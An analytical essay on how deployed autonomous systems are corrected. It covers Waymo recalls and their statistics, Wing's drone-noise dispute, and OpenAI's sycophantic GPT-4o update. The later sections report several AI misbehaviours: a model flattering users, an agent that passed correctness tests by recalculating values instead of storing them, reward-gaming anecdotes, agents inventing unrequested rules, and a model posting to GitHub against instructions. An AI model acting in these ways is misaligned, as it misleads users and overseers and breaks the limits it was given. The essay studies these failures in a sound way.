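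Rolling stops and freeway speeds don't fit the four faults, which apply only when there is one set of preferences to get right. Tesla's software did what the owner had chosen, and learning more about the owner's preferences wouldn't have protected anyone else at the junction. When people's preferences conflict, somebody has to decide whose prevail.

Some preferences become clear only when people encounter the machine. Dan Avedikian told Michigan Public (2024) about a driverless taxi that signalled a left turn and then didn't make it. He had expected better from a robot, though he does the same thing himself. After a driverless car from another company, Cruise, stalled in the middle of an intersection, a witness told Fortune (2023), "You can't make eye contact with it." People had little reason to ask for that when every car had a driver.

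### Who doesn't complain

Waymo can compare its crashes with an estimate for human drivers, but nobody counts how often human drivers startle pedestrians or honk at night, so it is hard to say whether the assertive Waymos are more annoying than the traffic around them. The company could learn more by giving the new style to only half its fleet for a month and comparing cancellations and close calls between the two halves. Frequent software updates also make the crash record harder to interpret. Koopman told Baron that past safety figures don't necessarily predict how the next version will perform.

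Complaints also attract attention for reasons unrelated to how much harm was done. People will watch a livestream of dozens of cars honking at each other. In October 2025, a Waymo killed a well-known cat in San Francisco, and Baron writes that a city supervisor then demanded that county voters get a say over robotaxis. A passenger who feels sick after a ride has nothing to film, and may book a human driver next time instead of complaining.

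Suppose 1,000 people try a service, 200 of them dislike its braking, and 150 of those stop using it. If the company surveyed the remaining 850 riders, 50 of them, or about 6%, would object to the braking, compared with 20% of everyone who tried the service. The company might conclude that it had largely solved the problem, even though it had not changed the car.

It could at least write to the 150, because it has their contact details, but it has none for people like David Ettehad, a Los Angeles driver. He told FOX 11 that he keeps his distance from driverless cars because he never knows how the software will react. No company's records will contain a complaint from him.

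## How deployed cars are corrected, and whether the corrections hold

Car companies find faults by monitoring their own cars as well as through complaints. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Nobody fined the company for it. Waymo's staff found the event through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect notice Waymo filed that December. Manufacturers write these notices, so each one is the company's account of its own fault, but they are still the most detailed public record of how a company corrects a driverless car.

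### From an incident to an update

Waymo received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November for driving around stopped school buses. NHTSA learned of the behaviour separately, through media reports that prompted it to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. The committee also began to analyse how much risk the behaviour added. A separate Safety Board decides whether a fault requires a recall.

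A company can also restrict how its cars operate while its engineers work on a fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district was still making the same request in mid-January.

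Waymo may have refused because it was comparing its cars with human drivers. Its Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, and Axios reports that the company believed its updated cars did better. That comparison is a sensible test of whether the cars make the roads more dangerous overall, but a less convincing reason to refuse a restriction that would have covered a few hours on school days.

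Before releasing an update, engineers can replay the original incidents in simulation, along with older scenarios that the change might have broken. In its notice, Waymo mentions only a "successful validation". A photograph in Ekbatani's article shows the company testing its software with Austin's school buses in December 2025, after the hotfix had reached every car.

Waymo installed the hotfix in stages between 5 and 17 November. A staged release limits the damage if an update is faulty, but it also makes early results hard to interpret. The Austin district told NHTSA about five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet.

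The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed it on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had updated the last car. In an ordinary recall, the filing starts the repair, because the owners have to hear about the defect and act. Waymo owns its cars and had already updated them, so this filing served instead to put the cause on the public record and give NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

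NHTSA also requires progress reports. For a later Waymo recall, it asked for eight quarterly reports and three annual ones (*Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Such reports were designed to track how many cars a manufacturer has repaired. A company that can update its whole fleet in 12 days will finish the repairs before the first report is due, so the reports would be more useful if they tracked whether the behaviour has come back.

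### Three attempts to keep cars out of closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five did so on 19 April. The company describes these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it amended on 2 July.

The Field Safety Committee started reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. The committee lifted the restriction once the company had introduced what it calls operational mitigations, which improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

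On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes that were under construction. They drove between the cones from the open lane next to the works, rather than entering by a closed ramp. In a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple said their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

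On 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars able to drive on freeways without a driver. In the first version of the recall notice, which NHTSA dates 17 June, Waymo promised to update the filing once it deployed a remedy. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had driven into one.

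The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

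California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from freeways that week. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

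On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. At the end of the month it was still working on the remedy, and the only protection was to keep the cars off freeways.

The April measures addressed cars that drove past closed ramps, but other cars later entered through cones. The June update also covered cones, yet cars still got into closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo said the autumn incidents arose in unusual circumstances. Each correction may therefore have worked for the situations that prompted it but not for similar ones.

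### Was it a wrong weight or poor perception?

In the June notice, Waymo gives two possible causes, which may have combined. The software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards, meaning it put too little weight on staying out of a construction zone, or it may have failed to recognise the zone, which is a perception failure. The Phoenix cars apparently failed to recognise the closures, while the Bay Area cars could have had either problem.

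A simple model shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose a car sees a hazard in its own lane and can avoid it by moving into the next lane. Let p be the probability that its software gives to the next lane being closed, w the penalty for entering a closed lane, and h the cost of staying behind the hazard. The car moves over when

p × w < h.

If w is 100 and h is 10, the car stays out of any lane with an estimated probability of closure above 10%. Software that misreads the cones might estimate the probability at 5%. The expected penalty is then 5, which is less than 10, so the car drives in. It would also drive in if the estimate were 90% but someone had set w at 11, because the expected penalty would be 9.9.

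Engineers with access to the car's logs can look up p and tell which problem they have. They can also stop the behaviour without fixing its cause. Raising w from 100 to 300 keeps the car with poor perception out of the closed lane, because 5% of 300 is 15. But the car will also stay out of any open lane to which it assigns more than a 3.3% chance of being closed, and may stay behind a hazard that it should have avoided. Waymo changed both recognition and priority in June, which was prudent if it wasn't sure of the cause. But when the incidents returned, nobody outside the company could tell which change had been inadequate.

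### Floods, police officers and school buses

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

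The perception system had worked at least partly here, so the fault was more likely in the planning or the weights. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another car may hit the stopped one from behind. Slowing down without stopping suits neither shallow water, which the car can cross, nor deep water, where it can lose control even at reduced speed.

Waymo first changed its maps and weather rules, on the day of the incident, to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the notice in May. NHTSA replied that the company would have to describe the remedy in an amended report.

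The recall over police hand signals stems from a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes based on the company's filing. An officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

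The weights seem to have been right, since the car obeyed the officer while the signal was in view. Its software failed to treat the instruction as still in force afterwards. A human driver who loses sight of a police officer behind a lorry knows that the officer is still there. Uber's test car in Tempe had a related weakness: its software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it relabelled her.

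The school-bus fault is the most instructive for anyone adding terms to an objective. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Before 20 August 2025, this feature had done no harm that the company knew of. A software release that day changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

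Waymo had included both letting buses through and stopping for children, but its objective, or the rules that served as one, wrongly put letting buses through first when the two conflicted. The mistake had no effect as long as the old software rarely predicted a conflict. The hotfix put staying still for a school bus above getting out of its way. A rulebook like nuTonomy's would have made engineers write down that order, but only if somebody had thought to compare the two rules.

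| Fault | Earliest incident given | Restriction | New software on every car | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | April, then 19 May | 29 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April | In development at filing | 6 May 2026 |
| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | None reported | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
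| Closed freeway lanes again | October 2026 | November | In development at filing | 19 November 2026 |

Waymo imposed most restrictions within about a day of an incident or of reviewing it. New software reached every car between eight weeks and six months after the earliest incident. Restrictions are quick because nobody needs to find the cause first, but keeping cars off freeways doesn't improve their ability to recognise cones.

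### Did the school-bus fix work?

The Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January, almost two months after the last car received the hotfix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix.

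The fix may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix was complete, and NHTSA's investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the year after. Most of the incidents would have followed the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the actual total isn't public. A fair comparison would also need the number of school buses the cars met.

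At least one later incident had a different cause. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*, a summary of other outlets' reporting. An update to the car's priorities couldn't have prevented the worker's mistake.

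Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. Citations are an imperfect measure because police don't see every violation, and schools were closed for much of the summer. But Waymo's 12 citations in autumn 2025 came within about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received about 37 in the roughly 22 school weeks from April to early November. If police are as likely to cite a Waymo as before, a drop to zero is far too large to be chance. The cars' behaviour around school buses has probably improved a great deal, though the hotfix alone was not enough.

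### How many miles show that a fix has worked

A fault that has not recurred may be gone, or it may simply be rare. If events happen at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below

3/n.

Suppose a fault used to put a car in a closed lane once per million freeway miles. It would take 3 million miles without an incident to show that the rate has fallen at all, and 30 million to show that it has fallen to a tenth. If each of the 3,871 recalled cars drove 50 freeway miles a day, which is only a guess, the fleet would cover 3 million miles in about 16 days and 30 million in about five months. A single incident would raise the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and two would raise it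 to 6.3/n.

Fatal crashes are much rarer. Traffic on American roads kills roughly one person per 80 million miles. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate, and it will have replaced the software many times before then.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same, and Waymo's freeway record shows how much depends on that. The reported list of autumn incidents begins on 1 October. If there were none in the 98 days after the cars returned to freeways on 25 June, the fleet had covered about 19 million miles by then, at the assumed 50 miles a day. The bound was therefore one incident per 6.3 million miles. Over the next 40 days, 4,488 cars driving the same distance would have covered about 9 million miles and had 11 incidents, or one per 800,000 miles. That is almost eight times the highest rate that the quiet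 summer seemed to allow. (The daily mileage cancels out of this comparison, as long as it didn't change.)

Either the list leaves out earlier incidents, or something changed in the autumn. A new software release could have reintroduced the fault, just as the August 2025 release exposed the fault with school buses. There may also have been more roadworks, or each car may have driven more on freeways. The company can find the cause in its own records, and knowing it matters more than driving another few million miles without an incident.

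Incidents in a fleet also tend to cluster. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May and three on 9 November. One confusing arrangement of cones can mislead every car that passes, so a hundred cars passing the same roadworks provide much less evidence than a hundred cars passing different ones. A safe record over n miles therefore supports a weaker claim than the 3/n bound.

### Rare surprises and ordinary ones

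Whether repeated corrections eventually make a car safe depends on how many kinds of dangerous failure there are. Suppose a company permanently fixes each kind after it first appears. If there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, a new car fails once every 100,000 miles on average. The rate is the same if there are a million kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

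| Miles the fleet has driven | Miles between surprises, 1,000 kinds | Miles between surprises, a million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 272,000 | 100,100 |
| 300 million | 2 million | 100,300 |
| 1 billion | 2.2 billion | 101,000 |

With 1,000 kinds of surprise, fixing faults as they appear works very well. With a million kinds, the company will have fixed about 3,000 faults after 300 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had reported by the end of June 2026. Its cars will be hardly any safer, because almost every surprise will be one that nobody has seen before and may never see again. Engineers then have to correct whole classes of situations at once, or give the car a safe response for when it doesn't understand what it sees. The obvious response is to stop, but stopped cars are a hazard on a freeway, and they blocked streets during San Francisco's power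 cut.

Waymo's recalls don't look much like the world with a million kinds of surprise. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* notes that construction zones are an everyday feature of American freeways and argues that a service that can't reliably detect them was not ready for highways. School buses are just as ordinary. Heavy rain and officers directing traffic are less common, but any city has plenty of both. Only the details are unusual, such as a gap between cones or a lorry that hides the officer at the wrong moment. The number of kinds of surprise depends partly on whether the software treats each of these variations as a new situation.

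The table also assumes that fixes are permanent and that nothing else changes. But companies keep releasing software, which can expose old faults, and expanding to new places. Waymo added freeways in November 2025 and planned to be in more than 20 cities in 2026. Suppose that each year's new software and new roads add four faults, and that each year's corrections remove 80% of those present. The number of faults eventually settles at five before each round of corrections and one afterwards, so it never reaches zero. The theorem that repeated updates to a proxy objective lead to improvement likewise requires that the machine not move too far between reviews.

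A company could bring the number down by expanding more slowly or by finding more of the faults before release. Judging by Waymo's history, useful tests would include a few hundred arrangements of cones or a week with a borrowed school bus, either of which would cost very little compared with a recall.

### Fewer crashes, and who carries the remaining risk

The strongest argument for correcting these cars while they stay in service is that they crash less than people do. In June 2026, TNW cited Waymo's claim that its cars had 13 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, or 92% fewer. If that figure or the company's later figure of 95% is about right, taking the cars off the road until they make no mistakes would send passengers back to more dangerous drivers.

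Reports of more accidents don't contradict this. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymos in the city tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data shows that the crash rate per million miles is falling. If a fleet drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes, its crash rate drops by a quarter, though residents still see more crashes.

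An average over all crashes can also hide an increased risk to one group. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of which injured a road worker, and driverless cars cause five over the same distance, two of which injure a road worker. The public as a whole is much safer, but road workers face twice the risk. They did not choose to help test how the software handles cones, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The same is true of children getting off a school bus.

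The freeway ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. At 50 freeway miles a day, 4,488 cars would drive about 82 million freeway miles a year. If human drivers had one serious crash per 10 million of those miles, they would have about eight a year, and cars that were 95% safer would prevent nearly all of them. Eleven incursions in 40 days come to about 100 a year. If one in 1,000 led to a collision, the ban would prevent about one collision every ten years, while human drivers covering the same miles would have nearly eight more serious crashes each year than the cars would.

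But nobody knows that the proportion is one in 1,000. Waymo says the 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries. That record is statistically compatible with a true proportion as high as about one in four, which would mean some 24 collisions a year in places where people are working on foot. Waymo's overall safety figures don't establish the proportion either, because they combine freeways with city streets, where its cars had driven for years before they used freeways. With so little evidence, a temporary restriction on the one kind of road where the fault occurs seems reasonable, and it leaves most of the service running.

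Having a lower average crash rate than human drivers doesn't excuse a company from correcting a known fault. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Although it was under the speed limit, it may still have been going too fast past the cars parked near the school.

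### Who can force a correction

NHTSA does not approve driving software before a company releases it. The agency acts once it suspects a defect, and it can begin with very little evidence, such as the news reports about school buses. It can then demand documents, as it did in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025). It can also order a recall, but the company may contest the order, so manufacturers and the agency usually agree on a voluntary recall.

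This process is thorough but slow. Almost 13 months passed between NHTSA's first investigation of how Waymos behave around school buses and its query about whether the remedy had worked. Waymo was allowed to keep driving near Austin's schools in the meantime. According to AutoSpies, the recall over hand signals became public six months after the crash partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how driverless cars should respond to officers directing traffic.

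Britain's system is closer to licensing. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must be authorised before its cars can drive themselves, and it remains responsible for how they drive. The government must monitor how the cars perform in use. It can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or make amends to those affected, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, also require advance approval and reports from the manufacturer on safety in service. Under such a system, a software release that changes how cars behave around school buses could be examined before it goes out. Whether this would have caught the August 2025 fault depends on the tests, because the change was to prediction and had no obvious connection to buses.

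California also relies on permits. The DMV approves the conditions in which a company's cars may operate, and the state's Public Utilities Commission reviews how the company protects passengers. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo sought the commission's approval for an updated safety plan after the DMV approved a larger operating area on 21 November 2025. The DMV can also withdraw permission quickly. It banned Waymo from freeways within days of the Burlingame incident and did not first have to prove what was wrong with the software.

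A state law that took effect in July 2026 gives police and emergency officials smaller powers. Police can give the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. The officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno could not do this. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to send the instruction to its cars. Fire crews therefore no longer have to wait for a software update to clear a street.

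The freeway ban applies until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the ban covers testing on freeways as well as carrying passengers, so Waymo can't collect the millions of uneventful freeway miles in California that would demonstrate a low rate of incursions. It will have to rely on simulation, closed tracks and perhaps driving in other states, and the DMV will have to decide how far to trust results from roads without work crews.

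## What delivery robots, drones and software agents add

Car companies can correct most faults with new software, and the maker of a chatbot can withdraw a faulty version in about a day. A drone company may have to redesign its propellers if neighbours object to the noise. Drones and chatbots each have a well-documented case of an unmet preference, and in both cases the company knew something about the preference before the complaints began.

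### Drones over Bonython

In July 2018, Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began delivering coffee, burritos and pharmacy goods to Bonython, a suburb of Canberra. It limited the trial to 164 customers, but the drones had to fly over other residents' homes to reach them.

The transcript of the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into drone delivery systems in the ACT* (2019) includes evidence from residents of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the region around Canberra. Neville Sheather said people had started going away at weekends to escape the drones. Carol Vincent, who ran the local Neighbourhood Watch, said neighbours had stopped speaking to one another and people had threatened, in front of police officers, to shoot the drones down. Both belonged to a group that campaigned against the trial, but Wing also recorded complaints about noise. By the company's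 own figures, 40% of the feedback it received from 119 residents was critical, and 91% of the critical feedback was about noise.

Wing's chief executive, James Burgess, told the committee that the company had been measuring its drone's noise for years. The drone produced 62 decibels at 25 metres, which he compared to road traffic, but he admitted that its unfamiliar, high-pitched sound drew attention in a way that the decibel figure did not reflect. Wing had taken noise into account but measured it inadequately, like the researchers who rewarded average traffic speed when they wanted short commutes.

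Wing could have known this before the trial. In June 2017, NASA researchers Christian and Cabell (2017) reported that the noise of small drones and road vehicles did not seem equivalent by standard noise measures. According to UAS Vision's *Drone Noise is More Annoying Than Any Other Vehicle*, the 38 listeners found drones more annoying at the same volume, as if a car were twice as close. PetaPixel's *Camera Drones Sound More Annoying Than Any Vehicle, NASA Finds* (2017) quotes NASA's conclusion that drone operators couldn't expect to avoid opposition just by keeping their drones no louder than delivery vehicles.

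Halving the distance to a sound source in the open adds about 6 decibels. NASA did not test Wing's drones, but if the same penalty applied to them, a drone at 62 decibels would annoy people as much as a car at 68 decibels.

Wing first tried changes that didn't need new hardware. It spread out its flight paths, flew more slowly between deliveries and stopped flying on Sundays, when a nearby dog-training club held most of its classes. Slower flight is quieter but lasts longer, and a new route moves some of the noise to other people's homes. These changes didn't affect the sound of a drone hovering over the house next door, which Burgess thought bothered people most.

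*Wing unveils quieter drone for its planned Gungahlin operations* (Bushnell, 2019) reports that Wing demonstrated quieter propellers on 8 March 2019. The flights over Bonython had ended in February, so the people whose complaints led to the new propellers never had them flown over their homes. Burgess put the new drone at 55 decibels, with a larger reduction of 10 to 12 decibels in the high-pitched range. With NASA's penalty added, 55 decibels from the drone is equivalent to 61 from a car, about the level Wing's original reading had seemed to indicate.

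How much neighbours benefit depends on how far they are from the drone. A reader who commented on Bushnell's article used a map to measure the distance from houses to their neighbours' driveways and found an average of about 10 metres, not 25. At 10 metres, the new drone would produce about 63 decibels, slightly more than the old one at 25. Distance could also explain why residents measured over 80 decibels during a delivery, since the old drone would have reached that level at about 3 metres.

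The total noise also depends on the number of flights. A reduction of 7 decibels cuts the sound energy of each flight to a fifth, so five times as many flights would bring the daily total back to its original level. Sheather told the committee that Bonython had never had more than 100 flights a day, and that Wing was talking about 11,000 deliveries a day across Canberra.

The quieter drone didn't end the dispute. The Canberra Times' *Wing's drones exceed suburban noise limits, test finds* reports that a later test measured 69 decibels, against a daytime limit of 45 in residential suburbs. Wing said this was the peak during a delivery. The company later introduced another model that "almost halves" the sound of an overhead flight, according to Canberra Daily's *Wing announces quieter drones for Gungahlin deliveries*. DroneDJ's *Shhh Wing to use quieter drones in Australia* (May 2021) still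 described complaints about a noise like a giant mosquito. Wing left Canberra in 2023, but Nelson's *Google Wing pauses drone deliveries in Canberra* (2023) attributes this to a move away from large warehouses, not to noise.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

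OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their answers. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, as the weights on time and braking shape a car's.

The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and newer data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

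The company had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Changes that look fine separately can still cause a problem together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, and each of three changes adds 0.8 to the flattering answer's score. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 1.2 points higher, so separate tests would show no problem. With two, its lead falls to 0.4, and with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.4 higher.

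OpenAI then ran automatic evaluations on the combined model. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on its release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery could raise the test result as well as the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

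A small trial can also easily miss rare harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 100,000 of them had tried the update without a single serious case, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 in 100,000, or 15,000 of the 500 million. User ratings can miss harm too, because someone the model talked into a bad decision may have given it a thumbs-up.

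OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But the reward signals used in training gave the preference against it too little weight, and no release test checked for sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the flattery, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

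OpenAI also changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if user trials look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. Letting testers' doubts stop a release is probably the most useful change, because a test for sycophancy can't detect the next missing preference. But testers will also have doubts about harmless changes, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its account how it will decide which doubts justify a delay.

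OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people come to regret flattering advice, but less if they come to enjoy it. Many people had also begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says was much less common a year earlier, so an objective that suited earlier uses could have become incomplete.

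### The requirement gap and the model gap

Wing checked its drones against a decibel reading at 25 metres, and OpenAI checked GPT-4o against scores from a short trial. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish two reasons why a machine can pass such a check and still disappoint people. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the written requirements say. The model gap is the difference between the conditions that the testers assumed and those the machine meets in use. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model.)

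Krentsel and colleagues' main example is a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. They gave their automated system the task of making one faster, and it produced a version that was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new version had stopped storing them and recalculated each one when asked. Nobody had written down that a store must keep the values its users give it, and the researchers admit that they hadn't thought to.

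The missing rule is a requirement gap, and the predictable test values are a model gap. Unpredictable values would have been enough to stop this trick, because the program couldn't have recalculated them. Writing down the rule might not have stopped it, since the program would still have passed the old tests. Krentsel and colleagues recommend fixing both gaps, which also offers some protection against other shortcuts.

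Waymo's honking cars show why one repair may not be enough. To catch the problem in testing, engineers needed to simulate a car park and count noise that disturbs neighbours as a fault. Without a rule about noise, the cars would have passed the test however often they honked. Even with that rule, tests only on streets would have missed the problem, because cars seldom reverse towards each other there.

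Requirements can fall short of what people want because they are incomplete, ambiguous, conflicting or out of date. Krentsel and colleagues doubt that anyone can certify that this gap is closed for a system in an open, changing world. Much of what people want is tacit, and they refine it when they see what the system does. For instance, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after a software agent has issued one. Software that predicts people's judgements wouldn't prove that the gap is closed, because it could match every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case.

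Engineers can sometimes close both gaps for a narrow task. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the right answer to each is known, so they can check every output. But this guarantees only the arithmetic, and the requirements are still incomplete if people also care how hot the circuit gets.

Better testing can close a third gap, where a program passes a test despite breaking a written requirement under conditions the testers considered. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks used to compare AI models, in which 7.8% of the solutions graded correct failed the original developers' tests.

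### Faster search and wider release

Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why software agents, which choose their own steps, make these gaps more harmful. Agents try far more solutions than people can. They also hallucinate, acting on requirements or facts they have made up, which widens the gaps. For example, an agent might silently drop duplicate refund requests because of a business rule nobody asked for. Finally, automatic deployment can spread a bad solution before anybody has looked at it.

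Suppose one possible program in 10,000 exploits a gap in the tests and scores higher than any program that doesn't. A developer who tries 20 programs at random has a 0.2% chance of finding such a program, while an agent that tries 20,000 has an 86% chance. Finding one is enough, because the agent keeps whichever program scores best. Agents also learn what the tests reward from each error message and test score, so their search isn't random.

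A human developer who came across the database trick would probably reject it, because developers know what a database is for. An agent may have read as much about databases, but nobody can rely on it to apply that knowledge when the written task doesn't ask for it.

Adding more automatic reviewers helps only with faults that they can recognise. If ten independent reviewers each missed a fault 30% of the time, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if all ten check the program against the same incomplete requirements, they can all miss a fault that the requirements don't cover.

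*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear to have succeeded. The paper also describes a hypothetical household robot whose objective is to reduce visible clutter. The robot could do this by putting things in the wrong cupboards or under tables, and the owner would not know where anything was.

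These accounts show that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of AI, but not how often, since the researchers chose them for being surprising. Some of the surprises were welcome. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The rules of Go define winning completely, so an odd move that wins is a good move. If a household robot scores well in an odd way, it is more likely that its objective has left something out.

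Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the usual cycle of programming and testing. When people reject what a system does, its developers keep the evidence, work out whether the program, the requirements, the assumed conditions or the tests were at fault, fix the fault, and release the new version gradually. Waymo follows much the same steps with its cars. Because the loop also revises the requirements, it doesn't rely on the fixed objective to which the 2026 information bound applies. But Krentsel and colleagues don't measure how much harm the loop would prevent, and they expect human judgement to become a bottleneck as programs get cheaper to produce.

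### Omitted preferences and broken instructions

Developers can fix an omitted preference by adding it to the objective and testing for it, but this doesn't help when a system disobeys an instruction it already has. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model working on a long task had posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it had been instructed not to.

A limit outside the model would have prevented this, such as giving the model no password for the site or blocking its internet connection. Developers can also train models to follow instructions more reliably, but a block works even when the training fails. Such a limit is like an operating restriction on a car.

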